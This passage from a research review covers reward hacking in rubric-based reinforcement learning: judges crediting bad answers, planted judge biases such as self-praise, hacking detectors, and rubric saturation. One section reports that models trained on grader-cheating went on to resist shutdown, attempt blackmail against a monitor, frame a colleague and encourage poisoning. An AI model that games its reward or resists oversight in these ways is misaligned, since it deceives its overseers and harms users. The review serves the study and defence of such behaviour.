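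- **Imprecise matching.** An answer says that the body makes more blood during pregnancy. This is the right topic, but it is not the claim in the criterion.

The grading instructions already required every judge to give credit only when an answer met all parts of a criterion, so a clearer instruction alone is unlikely to prevent the first error. Splitting the criterion in two might prevent it, but would make the rubric longer. The second error is harder to avoid because a judge can use its own knowledge of the subject to fill gaps in an answer without detecting them.

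*OPD Before RL* (2026) describes another error on RubricHub, similar to the one Meta found. A policy that first imitated examples and then trained on rubrics increasingly claimed to have met the criteria, even when the derivation or explanation the user wanted was missing. To measure the effect, the researchers searched for answers containing such claims and had Qwen3-32B regrade them. The new instructions forbade credit for a claim alone and required the judge to quote supporting text for each criterion about content. This requirement should also stop the judge from crediting some content that is only implied, since it can't quote a sentence that isn't in the answer.

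### The decline after step 200

The weak judge's false credits did not stop the policy from improving at first. For much of the run it learned things that the panel also valued, and then its real quality began to fall. HealthBench scores, which GPT-4.1 assigned on 1,000 conversations, followed a similar course but peaked earlier:

| Training step | Panel's score, weak judge | HealthBench, weak judge | HealthBench, strong judge |
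|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24.6 | 21.4 | 21.4 |
| 100 | 33.2 | 25.5 | 26.6 |
| 200 | 36.5 | 29.3 | 30.3 |
| 250 | 37.9 | 29.1 | 30.7 |
| 350 | 37.9 | 28.5 | 31.9 |
| 450 | 36.0 | 27.7 | 31.6 |

With the weak judge, the HealthBench score peaked at step 200 and then lost about a fifth of its gain. (The paper reports a 25 percent loss, but its scores give 19 percent.) With the strong judge, the score rose until step 350 and kept nearly all of its gain. The training judge's reward kept rising long after the weak-judge policy had peaked, so it did not reveal the decline.

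This is a milder form of the pattern Gao and colleagues found with reward models. Even at step 450, the policy trained with the weak judge scored well above the original model. On these figures, a developer who could afford only the weak judge would still gain from training and would lose little by stopping late. But the figures are incomplete, because HealthBench and the panel both grade with rubrics.

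### Better by the rubric, worse without it

Mahmoud and colleagues next asked the panel to compare the original model's answers with those of the policy trained in the medical run that used the strong judge. The panel preferred the trained policy on 85.8 percent of prompts when it used the rubrics, but preferred the original model on 78.4 percent when it judged without them.

The judges without rubrics rated each answer from 1 to 7 on five qualities and overall. They saw each pair in both orders. The same policies also answered HealthBench questions, so there are two sets of ratings:

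| Quality | Original model | After training | Change | Change on HealthBench questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 | +0.84 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 | −0.42 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 | −1.38 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 | −0.27 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 | +0.03 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 | −0.24 |

Only completeness clearly improved, and all three judges agreed on the direction of the main changes. Training with a strong judge reduced the loss of quality but didn't prevent it. In a comparison of all four runs, overall quality in medicine fell by 2.26 points with the weak judge and 0.95 with the strong one. In science it fell by 1.65 and 0.31, respectively. The best policy, from the science run with the strong judge, won only 37.6 percent of comparisons with the original model.

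Even the judges without rubrics were told to value conciseness, one of the five qualities named in their instructions, and to score a long list with several errors below a shorter, accurate answer. This favors the original model, whose answers were much shorter. But it doesn't easily explain the fall in factual correctness, which the judges rated separately and which matters most in medicine. Nobody asked patients or doctors, so it is unknown whether they would also prefer the original answers in four cases out of five.

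### What the rubrics left out

The rubrics consist mostly of criteria that reward an answer for including particular content. Mahmoud and colleagues used a language model to classify all 12,956 criteria and found that such criteria carried 90.2 percent of the weight, while criteria for avoiding errors or unwanted content carried 8.6 percent.

| What the criterion requires | Share of weight (%) | Met before training (%) | Met after training (%) |
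|---|---|---|---|
| A specific statement | 49.4 | 21.1 | 33.7 |
| A list of items | 17.9 | 28.0 | 46.1 |
| A style, such as plain language | 11.3 | 54.2 | 59.9 |
| A safety disclaimer | 8.4 | 25.6 | 60.4 |
| Mention of a topic | 3.3 | 35.0 | 58.4 |
| Absence of something unwanted | 5.0 | 59.4 | 53.0 |
| No factual errors | 3.6 | 36.2 | 39.1 |

The policy improved most on criteria that reward disclaimers or mentions of a topic, which are the easiest to meet. It improved much less on criteria that require specific statements, although these carry half of the weight.

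The imbalance is hard to avoid, because a rubric can list the facts a good answer should contain but not every way an answer could be wrong. Some of these rubrics include a general criterion that the answer contain no errors, but under a weighted sum, failing it lowers the score by the same small amount whether the answer contains one false claim or ten.

### Correlation and cause

The average answer in this run grew from 2,086 characters to 5,778, with more factual claims and more false ones. This may be because the rubric rewards answers for what they include, so the policy writes more, and longer answers contain more mistakes.

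To examine the link between rubric scores and errors, Mahmoud and colleagues compared each prompt's answers at eight checkpoints with that prompt's own average. Pooling all the answers would have been misleading because hard questions lead to both low scores and many errors, which hides any tendency for errors to increase as scores rise on the same question.

Within prompts, responses that met more of the inclusion criteria tended to be longer (r = 0.53) and to make more claims (r = 0.44), including, weakly, more false ones (r = 0.20). The share of claims that were false did not correlate with the number of criteria met (r = −0.01). This fits a policy that makes more claims at about the same accuracy better than one that becomes careless. Each answer would still contain more false claims.

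The researchers acknowledge that these correlations don't establish a cause. Rubric scores, length and claims all rose during training, and any two quantities that rise together will correlate. The smaller drop in quality on HealthBench questions doesn't establish a cause either. The researchers note that HealthBench gives more weight, 22.5 percent, to avoiding errors, but the policy never trained on HealthBench's rubrics, so that weight can't have affected its answers. A simpler explanation is that its answers to those questions lengthened less, by a factor of 1.7 instead of 2.8.

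Changing the reward is a better test. In *Eat Your Precision*, Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026) describe the usual rubric reward as a measure of *recall*, the share of the desired content that an answer includes. Their alternative, FORK, adds a reward for *precision*, the share of the answer's content that belongs there. A unit of the answer counts toward precision only if it is necessary according to the rubric and factually correct according to a separate grader.

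With the recall reward alone, the trained policy won only 10.6 percent of comparisons with the original model on RubricHub's medical questions, which confirms that training on these rubrics can produce answers that a judge rates as worse. With FORK it won 68.0 percent, and on HealthBench the rate rose from 22.1 to 74.1 percent. The answers became shorter but covered about as much of the rubric. These results are good evidence that the missing penalty caused much of the problem, but they don't show whether unnecessary or false content mattered more, because FORK changes how both are treated.

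Length may not be the main fault. In the medical experiment in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, grouping the criteria recovered a third of the lost quality, but making answers shorter recovered almost none. The experiment measured quality with physician-written criteria, not with judges instructed to value conciseness. Shortening an answer that misses the main decision does not improve it. In the grouped version, each group also has a clause describing a failure, and an answer that triggers the clause gets no credit for that group. The rubric can therefore penalize errors without listing all of them.

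### The self-internalization gap

A panel of frontier models is expensive to run throughout training. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a cheaper signal that needs only the policy and the rubric, which they call the *self-internalization gap*:

1. The policy receives the prompt together with the rubric and writes an answer that follows the criteria without mentioning them.
2. The software computes the log-probability that the policy gives to this answer when it sees both the prompt and the rubric.
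3. It computes the log-probability of the same answer when the policy sees only the prompt.
4. The gap is the log-probability from step 3 minus the one from step 2, averaged over many prompts.

The result is normally negative, since the answer is less likely without the rubric. Suppose the average log-probability per token is −0.6 with the rubric and −1.1 without it, a gap of −0.5. If these later become −0.6 and −0.8, the gap has narrowed to −0.2, and the policy has become more likely to write, without the rubric, the kind of answer it used to write only with it. When the gap stops narrowing, the policy has stopped learning what the rubric describes.

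In each of the four runs, the gap and the panel's score had a correlation between 0.91 and 0.97. In the medical run with the weak judge, the paper reports that both peaked at step 250, although the panel's score was practically the same at step 350. With the 14-billion-parameter policy, both peaked at step 200. With the largest policy, the gap peaked at step 325 and the panel's score at step 400. Stopping training where the gap peaked would have lost at most 0.13 points of the panel's score, compared with 0.45 to 1.81 points for choosing the checkpoint with the highest training reward.

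The panel's scores for answers written with the rubric in view stayed between 75 and 83 percent in medicine and between 65 and 69 percent in science. If those answers had become worse during training, the gap could have closed for the wrong reason, making the signal useless. The original model scored 75 percent in medicine when it could read the rubric. Without the rubric, the same model never exceeded 38 percent in the run with the weak judge, even after hundreds of training steps. The model could already do most of what the criteria required, and training only partly taught it when to do so.

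The match in where the two curves peak is stronger evidence than their high correlation, since curves from one run both tend to rise steeply at first and then level off. A more serious limitation is that the gap depends on the rubric. If the rubric ignores false claims, the policy can learn everything in it and still become less accurate. In the medical run with the strong judge, the gap peaked near the end of training, so a developer relying on it would have continued, even though the final policy lost to the original model on 78.4 percent of prompts.

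### How far to trust the panel

Mahmoud and colleagues checked the panel against medical and scientific experts, who had marked about 3,200 criteria in each subject as met or not met. They measured agreement using macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the two kinds of verdict. The panel's members scored between 79.4 and 81.3, while GPT-4o-mini scored 76.3 in medicine and 74.5 in science.

GPT-OSS-120B, the strong training judge, scored 80.2 and 80.1, as high as the panel's members. Unanimous panel verdicts scored about the same, at 80.5 and 80.3. So there is little reason to assume the panel is right when it rejects a credit the strong judge gave. The researchers regard their exploitation rates as a cautious lower bound on what people would find, but this seems doubtful for the runs with the strong judge. The contrast between weak and strong judges is better supported. The experts also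 marked answers from GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo, so the scores don't show how well the panel judges answers from policies trained against a judge, which might mislead the panel too.

The measured rate of exploitation can depend heavily on how the checking model is set up. *ImpossibleRubrics* (2026) tests model-written rubrics on tasks that have no valid solution, using answers designed to earn credit anyway. In one test, the researchers kept the same 45 rubrics, answers and judge scores, and changed only the configuration of the model that decided whether an answer had exploited the rubric. The exploitation rate was 33.3, 75.6 or 66.7 percent, depending on the configuration. This spread is larger than the rise from 39 to 65 percent in the medical run. That rise can't be due to a configuration change, because the panel's configuration stayed the same throughout the run, but the absolute level could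 be quite different with another panel.

The researchers also did only one training run for each combination of subject, judge and model size. They estimated how much their results depended on the choice of test prompts, but not how much the results would vary between runs with different random draws. They don't explain why some judges are easier to exploit than others, a question that *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) investigates by planting known biases in a judge.

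### Letting a program decide where it can

One way to address judge error is to give the judge fewer decisions. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Huawei, does this for questions about images. Some of its criteria have a definite answer, such as a time, a number or the position of an object. For these, a language model only extracts the value from the policy's answer, and a program compares it with the correct one. A judge scores the remaining criteria.

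Suppose a picture shows a station clock at 18:15. The extracting model reads the policy's answer and reports the time stated there, without seeing the picture or the correct time. If it had the correct time, it might report that instead, and if it had the picture, it might read the clock itself. Hiding both removes one opportunity for a judge to fill gaps in an answer with its own knowledge.

Yu and colleagues also changed how criteria add up, so that an answer gets zero total reward if it fails any essential criterion or only partly meets two of them.

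They tested the grading model on 1,000 deliberately bad answers. The table shows how often it gave credit that an answer did not deserve:

| Type of bad answer | With program checks (%) | Without program checks (%) | Correct values visible to the grader (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No final answer | 11.5 | 15.1 | 15.7 |
| Off the topic | 1.5 | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| Wrong but plausible | 5.6 | 7.1 | 7.5 |
| Designed to fool the grader | 18.0 | 21.2 | 22.4 |

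All three versions were right about 95 percent of the time on ordinary answers, so testing only on those would have missed the difference. But the improvement is modest. On answers designed to fool the grader, undeserved credit was more common for criteria with program checks (21.4 percent) than for those left to the judge (13.7 percent). A program compares values exactly, but a language model still has to find the value in the answer, and a confident, technical-sounding answer can lead the model to report a value that isn't there.

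The trained policy, a Qwen model with 30 billion parameters, averaged between 77.7 and 78.2 over 15 visual benchmarks, depending on the training data. Training only on whether the final answer was correct gave 76.4 to 77.4, and the original model scored 73.5. Rubric training scored higher on all three datasets, but it differed from answer-only training in several ways, so the program checks may account for only part of the gain of about one point. Yu and colleagues also chose each run's best checkpoint by its benchmark scores, which inflates the results for both methods.

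A program could check about 61 percent of the criteria in the data for their grading model. It could check far fewer for medical advice. For example, a program could check a dose, but it couldn't decide whether an answer explains why ibuprofen makes a blood-pressure tablet less effective.

### Repairing a rubric before training

Program checks do nothing about criteria that are missing. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Armor*, look for those before training begins. (They are a different group from the one behind *Tournament-GRPO*.) Their method, RubricArmor, has one language model attack a rubric and another repair it:

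1. A model writes a first rubric from the question alone.
2. An attacker writes an answer that should meet every criterion but fail the task, and describes the fault.
3. The grading model checks that the answer really gets full marks. A separate judge, which does not see the rubric, checks that the fault is real and serious.
4. If both checks succeed, a repair model revises the rubric. The revision stands only if the bad answer now loses marks and a reviewer finds that the other valid criteria are intact.
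5. The cycle repeats up to seven times, or until three rounds in a row bring no accepted change.

In one example, the question is about the capital of France. The first rubric checks only that the answer names Paris, so an answer that puts Paris in Asia gets full marks. The repaired rubric also checks the location.

Yang and colleagues measured the quality of the rubrics by how often they gave the higher score to the answer known to be better in a pair. RubricArmor averaged 77.1 percent over nine test sets, compared with 70.1 for the unrepaired rubrics and 74.0 for the best competing method. The average fell to 71.7 percent when the attacker only described possible faults instead of writing out bad answers, and to 72.8 when it wrote answers without trying to make them bad. On one group of tests, the number of criteria per rubric rose only from 4.4 to 4.7, so the gain came from better criteria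 rather than longer lists.

They then trained three small Qwen models on 2,000 everyday requests with each kind of rubric. RubricArmor did best in 13 of 15 comparisons. It raised the 7-billion-parameter model's length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval from 28.9 to 33.6 percent, while the best competing method reached 32.4. One competing method had a slightly higher win rate than RubricArmor before the correction but a lower one after it, which suggests that some of its apparent gain came from longer responses.

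The evidence that RubricArmor reduces reward hacking is still indirect, because the researchers did not measure an exploitation rate or compare the judge with an outside panel during training. On difficult HealthBench conversations, the 7-billion-parameter policy improved most in completeness, by 35 percent. Its accuracy improved by 11 percent, but two competing methods did better on that measure. The separate judge that confirms each fault is also a language model, and its mistakes can end up in the rubric.

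Repair also works on one fault at a time. A rubric that checks whether an answer places Paris in Europe would still give full marks to one that puts the city on the Danube, unless the attacker had thought of that error too. FORK checks every claim in an answer, so it does not need to foresee the mistake, but it needs a grader that can recognize false claims. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) removes criteria at random during training without rewriting them. RubricArmor's repairs end before the policy writes its first rollout, so they have to be based on predictions of what the policy will learn to exploit.

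## Planting a known bias in the judge (CHERRL)

The exploitation rates from Scale AI's runs measure a judge's errors, but they don't show which weakness the policy learned to exploit. A real judge has several weaknesses. If it favors both long and flattering answers, and the policy's answers become longer and more flattering, researchers can't tell which change raised the score. Some of the rise may even be real improvement, since the true quality of an open-ended answer is unknown. Researchers also don't know when the exploitation began, so they can't check whether a warning system would have caught it in time.

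In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues avoid these problems by adding a known bias to the judge and recording how the policy responds. They call the system CHERRL (Controllable Hacking Environment for Rubric-based RL).

### A score in three parts

The starting point is a simple model of the score that a judge gives an answer:

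J = r_true + B + ε

Here r_true is the answer's real quality, B is the combined effect of the judge's biases, and ε is random noise. Reward hacking means that the average B rises while the average r_true stays level or falls. Only J is visible in ordinary training.

CHERRL makes one bias visible by calculating the reward from two judges:

reward = clean score + α × b

The clean score comes from a judge that applies the rubric in the usual way. A second judge checks only for one planted feature, and b is 1 if the answer has it and 0 if not. The size of the bonus is α, which is 0.5 in the main experiments. Both judges are the same model, Qwen3.5-27B, with different instructions.

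Suppose the planted feature is self-praise, and the policy writes two answers to the question about ibuprofen. One explains the interaction well and gets a clean score of 0.7. The other is vague and gets 0.4, but it ends by praising itself, and the bonus for that raises its reward to 0.9. GRPO reinforces the worse answer. A bonus that every answer earns cancels out, like a saturated criterion, so the policy can discover a bias only if some of its rollouts happen to show the feature and others don't.

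Wang and colleagues planted four biases, one per run. The lexical bias rewards particular wording, such as "feel free" in a closing line. The tone bias rewards warm phrases that wish the user well, the self-praise bias rewards answers that praise their own quality, and the format bias rewards a fixed three-part structure.

The clean score is free of the planted bias but still includes any other bias the judge has. As a check, two of the researchers graded answers from 24 training steps with the same rubrics. Their scores differed from the judge's by 0.095 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1.

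### What the planted biases did to the policy

The researchers trained the policy, Qwen3-4B, on either VerInstruct, a set of instruction-following tasks, or HealthBench, which gave eight combinations of bias and dataset. The policy learned to collect the bonus in six of them. It did not learn to do so for tone on VerInstruct or format on HealthBench, and the researchers suspect that it produced these features too rarely to discover the reward for them.

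They then tested the six policies, along with policies trained on the clean score alone:

| Reward during training | IFBench, after training on VerInstruct | HealthBench, after training on HealthBench |
|---|---|---|
| None (Qwen3-4B) | 31.7 | 42.8 |
| Clean score only | 33.3 | 47.4 |
| With lexical bias | 27.3 | 44.4 |
| With tone bias | – | 43.2 |
| With format bias | 27.3 | – |
| With self-praise bias | 23.7 | 36.1 |

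The self-praise bias did the most damage in both subjects. On HealthBench, the policies trained with the lexical and tone biases missed most of the gain that clean training would have given. Both still scored slightly above the original model, so a developer who compared only the scores before and after training would have considered the training a modest success.

The damage could be invisible on a general benchmark. On Arena-Hard, the self-praise policy trained on VerInstruct scored 10.5, while the cleanly trained policy scored 8.5. Wang and colleagues suggest that the model that grades the benchmark may favor the learned habits.

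### Locating the onset

The researchers combine two signals to determine when hacking starts. The first is the gap between the average reward and the average clean score. By construction, this gap equals the bonus α times the share of answers that earn it, so with a bonus of 0.5, a gap of 0.10 means that one answer in five earns the bonus. A text-matching program measures the second signal, which is how common the planted feature is among answers with a reward of at least 0.99.

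Wang and colleagues averaged both signals over five training steps and defined the onset as the first step at which each exceeded its threshold. Because any threshold is somewhat arbitrary, they tried 12 combinations, with gap thresholds from 0.08 to 0.12 and share thresholds from 15 to 30 percent. They used the most frequent result as the reference onset and the earliest and latest results as its range.

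Neither signal requires the clean score to stop rising. The onset therefore marks when the policy starts to collect the bonus regularly, which may come before any loss of quality. Answers with the planted feature also enter the high-reward set more easily, because with the bonus they need a clean score of only 0.49.

| Dataset and bias | Onset (step) | Range | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench, tone | 68 | 68–79 | 1.02 |
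| HealthBench, lexical | 91 | 91–95 | 0.91 |
| HealthBench, self-praise | 460 | 460–466 | 0.57 |
| VerInstruct, lexical | 116 | 115–161 | 1.09 |
| VerInstruct, format | 301 | 301–443 | 0.86 |
| VerInstruct, self-praise | 478 | 478–492 | 0.53 |

### What speeds or slows hacking

The odds ratio in the last column measures whether the planted feature is more common in good answers or bad ones before hacking starts. Suppose that among early answers, 10 of 100 good ones praise themselves and 20 of 100 bad ones do. The odds are 10/90 and 20/80, so the ratio is 0.44. A ratio below 1 means the feature is more common in bad answers. Wang and colleagues calculated the ratio from the first 60 steps and counted an answer as good if its clean score was above 0.5.

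Within each dataset, the lower the ratio, the later the onset. The CHERRL paper explains that training reinforces whatever good answers have in common, so a feature that often occurs in them spreads even without its bonus. By the same explanation, a feature typical of bad answers spreads only if its bonus outweighs the penalty those answers receive.

The explanation is plausible, but six runs are little evidence for it. The three runs on each dataset would fall into the predicted order by chance one time in six, and both datasets would do so one time in 36. The paper's figures also don't support its claim that the relationship holds for other bonus sizes. With bonuses of 0.3 and 1.0, the lexical bias on HealthBench had a lower odds ratio than the format bias on VerInstruct, yet the policy found it much earlier. This comparison is between datasets, so it doesn't refute the explanation, but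 the paper tested multiple biases on the same dataset only with a bonus of 0.5. The odds ratio also doesn't account for how common a feature is, which may matter as much.

Raising the bonus from 0.3 to 1.0 moved the onset of the lexical bias on HealthBench from step 133 to step 70. The onset of the format bias moved from step 316 to step 262, but the feature reached 20 percent of high-reward answers at about step 170 regardless of the bonus. A larger bonus widens the gap even if the policy's behavior is the same, so part of the shift for the format bias may come from the definition of onset.

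Once the policy had found a bias, it usually exploited it quickly. The feature's share rose by at least 40 percent within 100 steps in every run except the one with the format bias. Wang and colleagues attribute the exception to the format being harder to produce. When they asked Qwen3-4B for each feature, it produced the other three in 95 to 100 percent of attempts but the format in only 66 percent.

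Chance also affects when hacking begins. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) studied 325 training runs on programming tasks with known loopholes. They defined onset as the first step at which half of the rollouts cheat, and found that it varied considerably between runs with identical settings. When they used the median onset of five runs to predict the median of five others, the error averaged 23.5 percent. Given that much variation, chance could easily explain the difference between steps 68 and 91 in CHERRL, but almost certainly not the difference between steps 91 and 460.

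Deng and colleagues also found that a policy that cheated more often before training did not always reach the onset sooner. Using more rollouts per prompt made the onset earlier, and so did ordering the tasks from easy to hard. Their simulator, fitted to ten runs of a smaller model, predicted the median onset for new settings with an error of 11.3 percent. Developers could use such predictions to choose safer settings before an expensive run, at least where they already know the loophole and can detect its use.

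### Finding the onset from training logs

Because the onset of hacking is known in CHERRL, researchers can also use it to test detectors. Wang and colleagues built the Reward Hacking Detection Agent (RHDA), a language model with tools for reading training logs and running calculations. It can read the prompts, answers, rubrics and total rewards, but not the clean scores or the bonus. In successful cases, it compares early answers with late ones, picks out a feature the policy may be exploiting, counts how often that feature appears at several training steps, and narrows down when it began to spread.

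They compared RHDA with Claude Code, a general programming agent, and with a simple monitor that reads three answers at each of 16 steps:

| Detector | Total distance from the reference onsets (steps) | Runs missed |
|---|---|---|
| RHDA, Qwen3.5-plus | 120 | 0 of 6 |
| RHDA, Qwen3.5-397B | 167 | 0 of 6 |
| Claude Code, Qwen3.5-plus | 198 | 0 of 6 |
| Claude Code, Claude Sonnet | 269 | 0 of 6 |
| Claude Code, Claude Opus | 274 | 0 of 6 |
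| Claude Code, Claude Haiku | 420 | 0 of 6 |
| Simple monitor | 217 (three runs only) | 3 of 6 |

The best version of RHDA was off by 20 steps on average. Most of its error came from the format run, where it was 82 steps late but still within the reference range. The same model was less accurate inside Claude Code, so RHDA's procedure seems to help. RHDA costs about five cents per run.

All six test runs contained hacking, however, so the results don't show how often RHDA would raise a false alarm. The researchers had suitable runs to test this, including the two in which the policy never found the bias. RHDA also read each log after training had ended, when the fully developed hacking was visible and easier to trace backward. A detector used during training would not have that advantage.

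RHDA identified when the change happened more accurately than why it happened. In the run with the tone bias, one version listed padding with commentary as the cause, and the other listed long answers. A developer could use either result to choose an earlier checkpoint, but might then repair the wrong part of the judge.

### Judges that reason before scoring

Another way to control the experiment is to decide in advance which judge counts as correct, as Gao and colleagues did with their gold model. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, did this at Meta and Yale to find out whether a judge is harder to exploit if it reasons before it gives a score. (They are a different group from the one behind *OpenRubrics*.)

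The gold judge was GPT-OSS-120B, which scored answers from 0 to 9. Smaller Qwen3 judges, with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, learned from about 164,000 of its scores. Some learned to output a score immediately, while others learned to imitate the gold judge's written reasoning and then went through reinforcement learning. Each judge then provided the reward for training policies for up to 1,200 steps, and the gold judge graded the policies' answers to 1,000 new prompts.

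Every policy trained with a judge that did not reason ended in severe reward hacking. The training judge's scores approached the maximum of 9 while the gold judge's scores fell. Larger judges raised the peak gold score and delayed the fall, but did not prevent it. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) likewise reports that, within one family of models, policies exploit weaker judges sooner. A KL divergence penalty did not prevent the hacking either.

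With reasoning judges of 4 and 8 billion parameters, the gold judge's scores kept rising. Agreement with the gold judge before policy training, where 100 is perfect, did not predict this difference:

| Training judge | Agreement with the gold judge | Gold judge's scores for the policy |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | fell after a peak |
| 14B, no reasoning, with rubrics | 89.7 | fell after a peak |
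| 8B, reasoning, without imitating the gold judge | 86.0 | fell after a peak |
| 4B, reasoning | 85.9 | kept rising |
| 8B, reasoning | 89.3 | kept rising |

The results for the judge with rubrics are the most relevant to rubric-based training. The gold judge wrote a rubric for each prompt, which raised the agreement of an untrained 14-billion-parameter judge from 41.7 to 60.9. Once the judge was trained, the rubrics added only about two points, and the policies still learned to exploit it. A rubric can therefore improve a judge's accuracy on ordinary answers without making it much harder to fool.

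Judges that wrote about 980 tokens of reasoning before scoring led to better results than those that wrote 200, and judges that wrote only 43 led to the most hacking. In a smaller test with pairwise grading, reasoning judges again did better, but training with pairwise grading took about six times as long as training with absolute grading.

When Liu and colleagues read the answers, though, they found that the policies had learned to mislead the gold judge, so its rising scores did not mean that the answers were better. They also found that high scores from one judge can carry over to others without any improvement in the answers. Researchers have found that judges sometimes credit answers that have no content.

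The reasoning judges learned from the gold judge's reasoning, so they may have picked up its weaknesses too. If two judges share a bias, it affects both scores, and comparing them doesn't reveal it. CHERRL has the same limitation, because its clean score comes from the same model as the planted bias. Using a reference judge from another developer reduces this risk, but it can't replace reading some of the answers.

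### From cheating a grader to behaving badly elsewhere

A policy that learns to exploit its judge might also change in ways that have nothing to do with grading. Taylor, Chua and colleagues (2025) tested this in *School of Reward Hacks* by training GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1-mini and Qwen3 models with 8 and 32 billion parameters to imitate more than a thousand written examples of harmless cheating. The tasks were short and unimportant, such as writing a poem or a simple function, and each example answer exploited the grading method instead of doing the task well.

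The models then exploited graders in new situations. They preferred graders who knew less, and when they could write their own reward function, they wrote one that gave them high rewards. GPT-4.1 also behaved badly in ways unrelated to grading: it wrote fantasies about establishing a dictatorship, encouraged users to poison their husbands, and tried to avoid being shut down. Taylor and colleagues call these results preliminary and say they need confirmation with more realistic data and training.

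The main reason for caution is that these models imitated cheating that someone else had written, whereas in reinforcement learning the policy must first produce the cheat itself. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) suggests this difference matters, because reinforcement learning has fewer cheats to reward if a method makes cheating rarer from the start, while written examples teach cheating directly.

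Experiments with reinforcement learning partly support Taylor and colleagues. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) trained Llama-3.3-70B on 103 programming problems with deliberately wrong tests and gave it hints about how to cheat. As cheating became more common, so did bad behavior in unrelated scenarios, such as blackmail to stop a monitoring system. Bad behavior did not rise in runs where the model never learned to cheat. When the prompt described cheating as acceptable, the model still learned to cheat, but in other scenarios it behaved about as well as models that had not. The effect therefore seems to depend on both the cheating and what the model associates with it.

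Training on documents had a less predictable effect. Before reinforcement learning, Jose and Stastny also trained the model on about 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking as acceptable. The model then described reward hacking favorably, but after reinforcement learning it behaved worse than models not trained on the documents. Its misalignment scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 across runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for the other models.

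*(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, 2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, reports weaker results with four open models. With hints in the prompt, all four learned to cheat under most settings, but the overall rate of bad behavior was only 4.0 to 6.4 percent in the runs it identifies as the worst. One 7-billion-parameter model reached 12.8 percent when it was first trained on documents about the cheats. Most of that bad behavior came from a single scenario, in which the model framed a colleague in 65 percent of cases. GPT-OSS-120B hardly changed when it learned to cheat from hints.

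Cheating learned through reinforcement learning can therefore spread to other behavior, but much less reliably than the GPT-4.1 examples might suggest. These follow-up experiments all used programming tasks, where cheating is easy to recognize. A policy that has learned to close with "feel free to ask" may not change in the same way. Wang and colleagues tested their policies only for ability.

### From planted biases to ordinary judges

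Planting a bias gives strong evidence about cause because the runs on each dataset use the same starting policy, training data and clean judge, and differ only in the bonus. Apart from chance differences between runs, the self-praise bonus explains why one policy scored 36.1 on HealthBench and another scored 47.4. The bonus also lets researchers date the start of hacking and test a detector against that date, which they can't do in ordinary training.

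CHERRL can't show how often such biases matter in practice, because Wang and colleagues chose both the biases and their size. A bonus of 0.5 is half of the clean scale, and even their smallest, 0.3, is large. An ordinary judge's bias toward self-praise might add only a few hundredths, and nobody has tested whether the policy would find such a small reward within a normal training run. The planted biases also concern style, whereas the judges in Scale AI's runs mostly erred on content. To estimate how common a bias is, researchers would have to run the judges that developers actually use on the same answers with and without the suspected feature, and compare the grades.

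## Rewriting the criteria as the model changes (DR Tulu and successors)

As the policy improves, more of a static rubric's criteria saturate, and GRPO has less to learn from. Several research groups therefore rewrite the criteria during training. The new criteria usually lead to better answers than the old ones. It is less clear whether changing the rubric during training helps in itself, because the new criteria are also better, and a stronger model often writes them.

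### How often criteria stop separating answers

Tian, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *RARE*, tracked saturation for each criterion. They trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to write video scripts, generating eight scripts per request and scoring them on a rubric of three to eight criteria. The share of initial criteria on which all eight scripts had at some point received full marks kept growing, and grew faster late in training.

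The method replaces saturated criteria, so its logs also record how common saturation was. In one set of runs, 3,336 of 10,688 groups (31 percent) led to a replacement. Only 6 percent of those groups had more than three saturated criteria, so criteria tended to saturate a few at a time.

Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric*, counted the groups in which every answer got the same total reward. They trained one Qwen3-8B model both to answer questions and to write rubrics, switching between the two tasks on a fixed schedule, and tested it on 100 prompts:

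| Training step | Groups with identical rewards (%) |
|---|---|
| 200 | 32 |
| 400 | 27 |
| 600 | 27 |
| 800 | 29 |
| 1,000 | 44 |

Updating the rubric writer on a schedule did not prevent the rise at the end. The policy's average score on five benchmarks also barely changed, from 60.8 at step 500 to 61.0 at step 1,000.

Four answers about ibuprofen may receive equal rewards because they are nearly identical or because the rubric ignores their differences. A sharper criterion helps in the second case but can do little in the first. Chen and colleagues' method, RACE, distinguishes the two cases by measuring how many three-word sequences the answers share and using a separate model to measure how similar they are in meaning. It leaves both kinds of group out of the policy update but saves those with varied answers for training the rubric writer. When saturation persists, RACE stops training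 the policy and trains the rubric writer until that stops yielding improvement.

With RACE, 24.5 percent of groups had identical rewards, and that share did not keep rising. The policy averaged 73.0 on eight benchmarks in mathematics, code, reasoning and knowledge, compared with 71.3 for the fixed schedule and 71.0 for static rubrics from GPT-4.1. These benchmarks have checkable answers, so the gain does not depend on a judge's preferences. But the average fell to 70.8 when the policy also trained on the groups that RACE leaves out. Much of the gain may therefore come from discarding useless groups, as DAPO did for mathematics, rather than from better criteria.

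### Why errors among the best answers matter most

*Chasing the Tail* (Junkai Zhang and colleagues, ICLR 2026) gives a theoretical reason to care about saturation. It argues that over-optimization comes mainly from a reward's failure to separate excellent answers from very good ones. Training moves probability toward the answers with the highest rewards, so scoring errors among the best answers affect much of what the policy later writes. Errors among poor answers matter less because the policy will soon hardly produce such answers.

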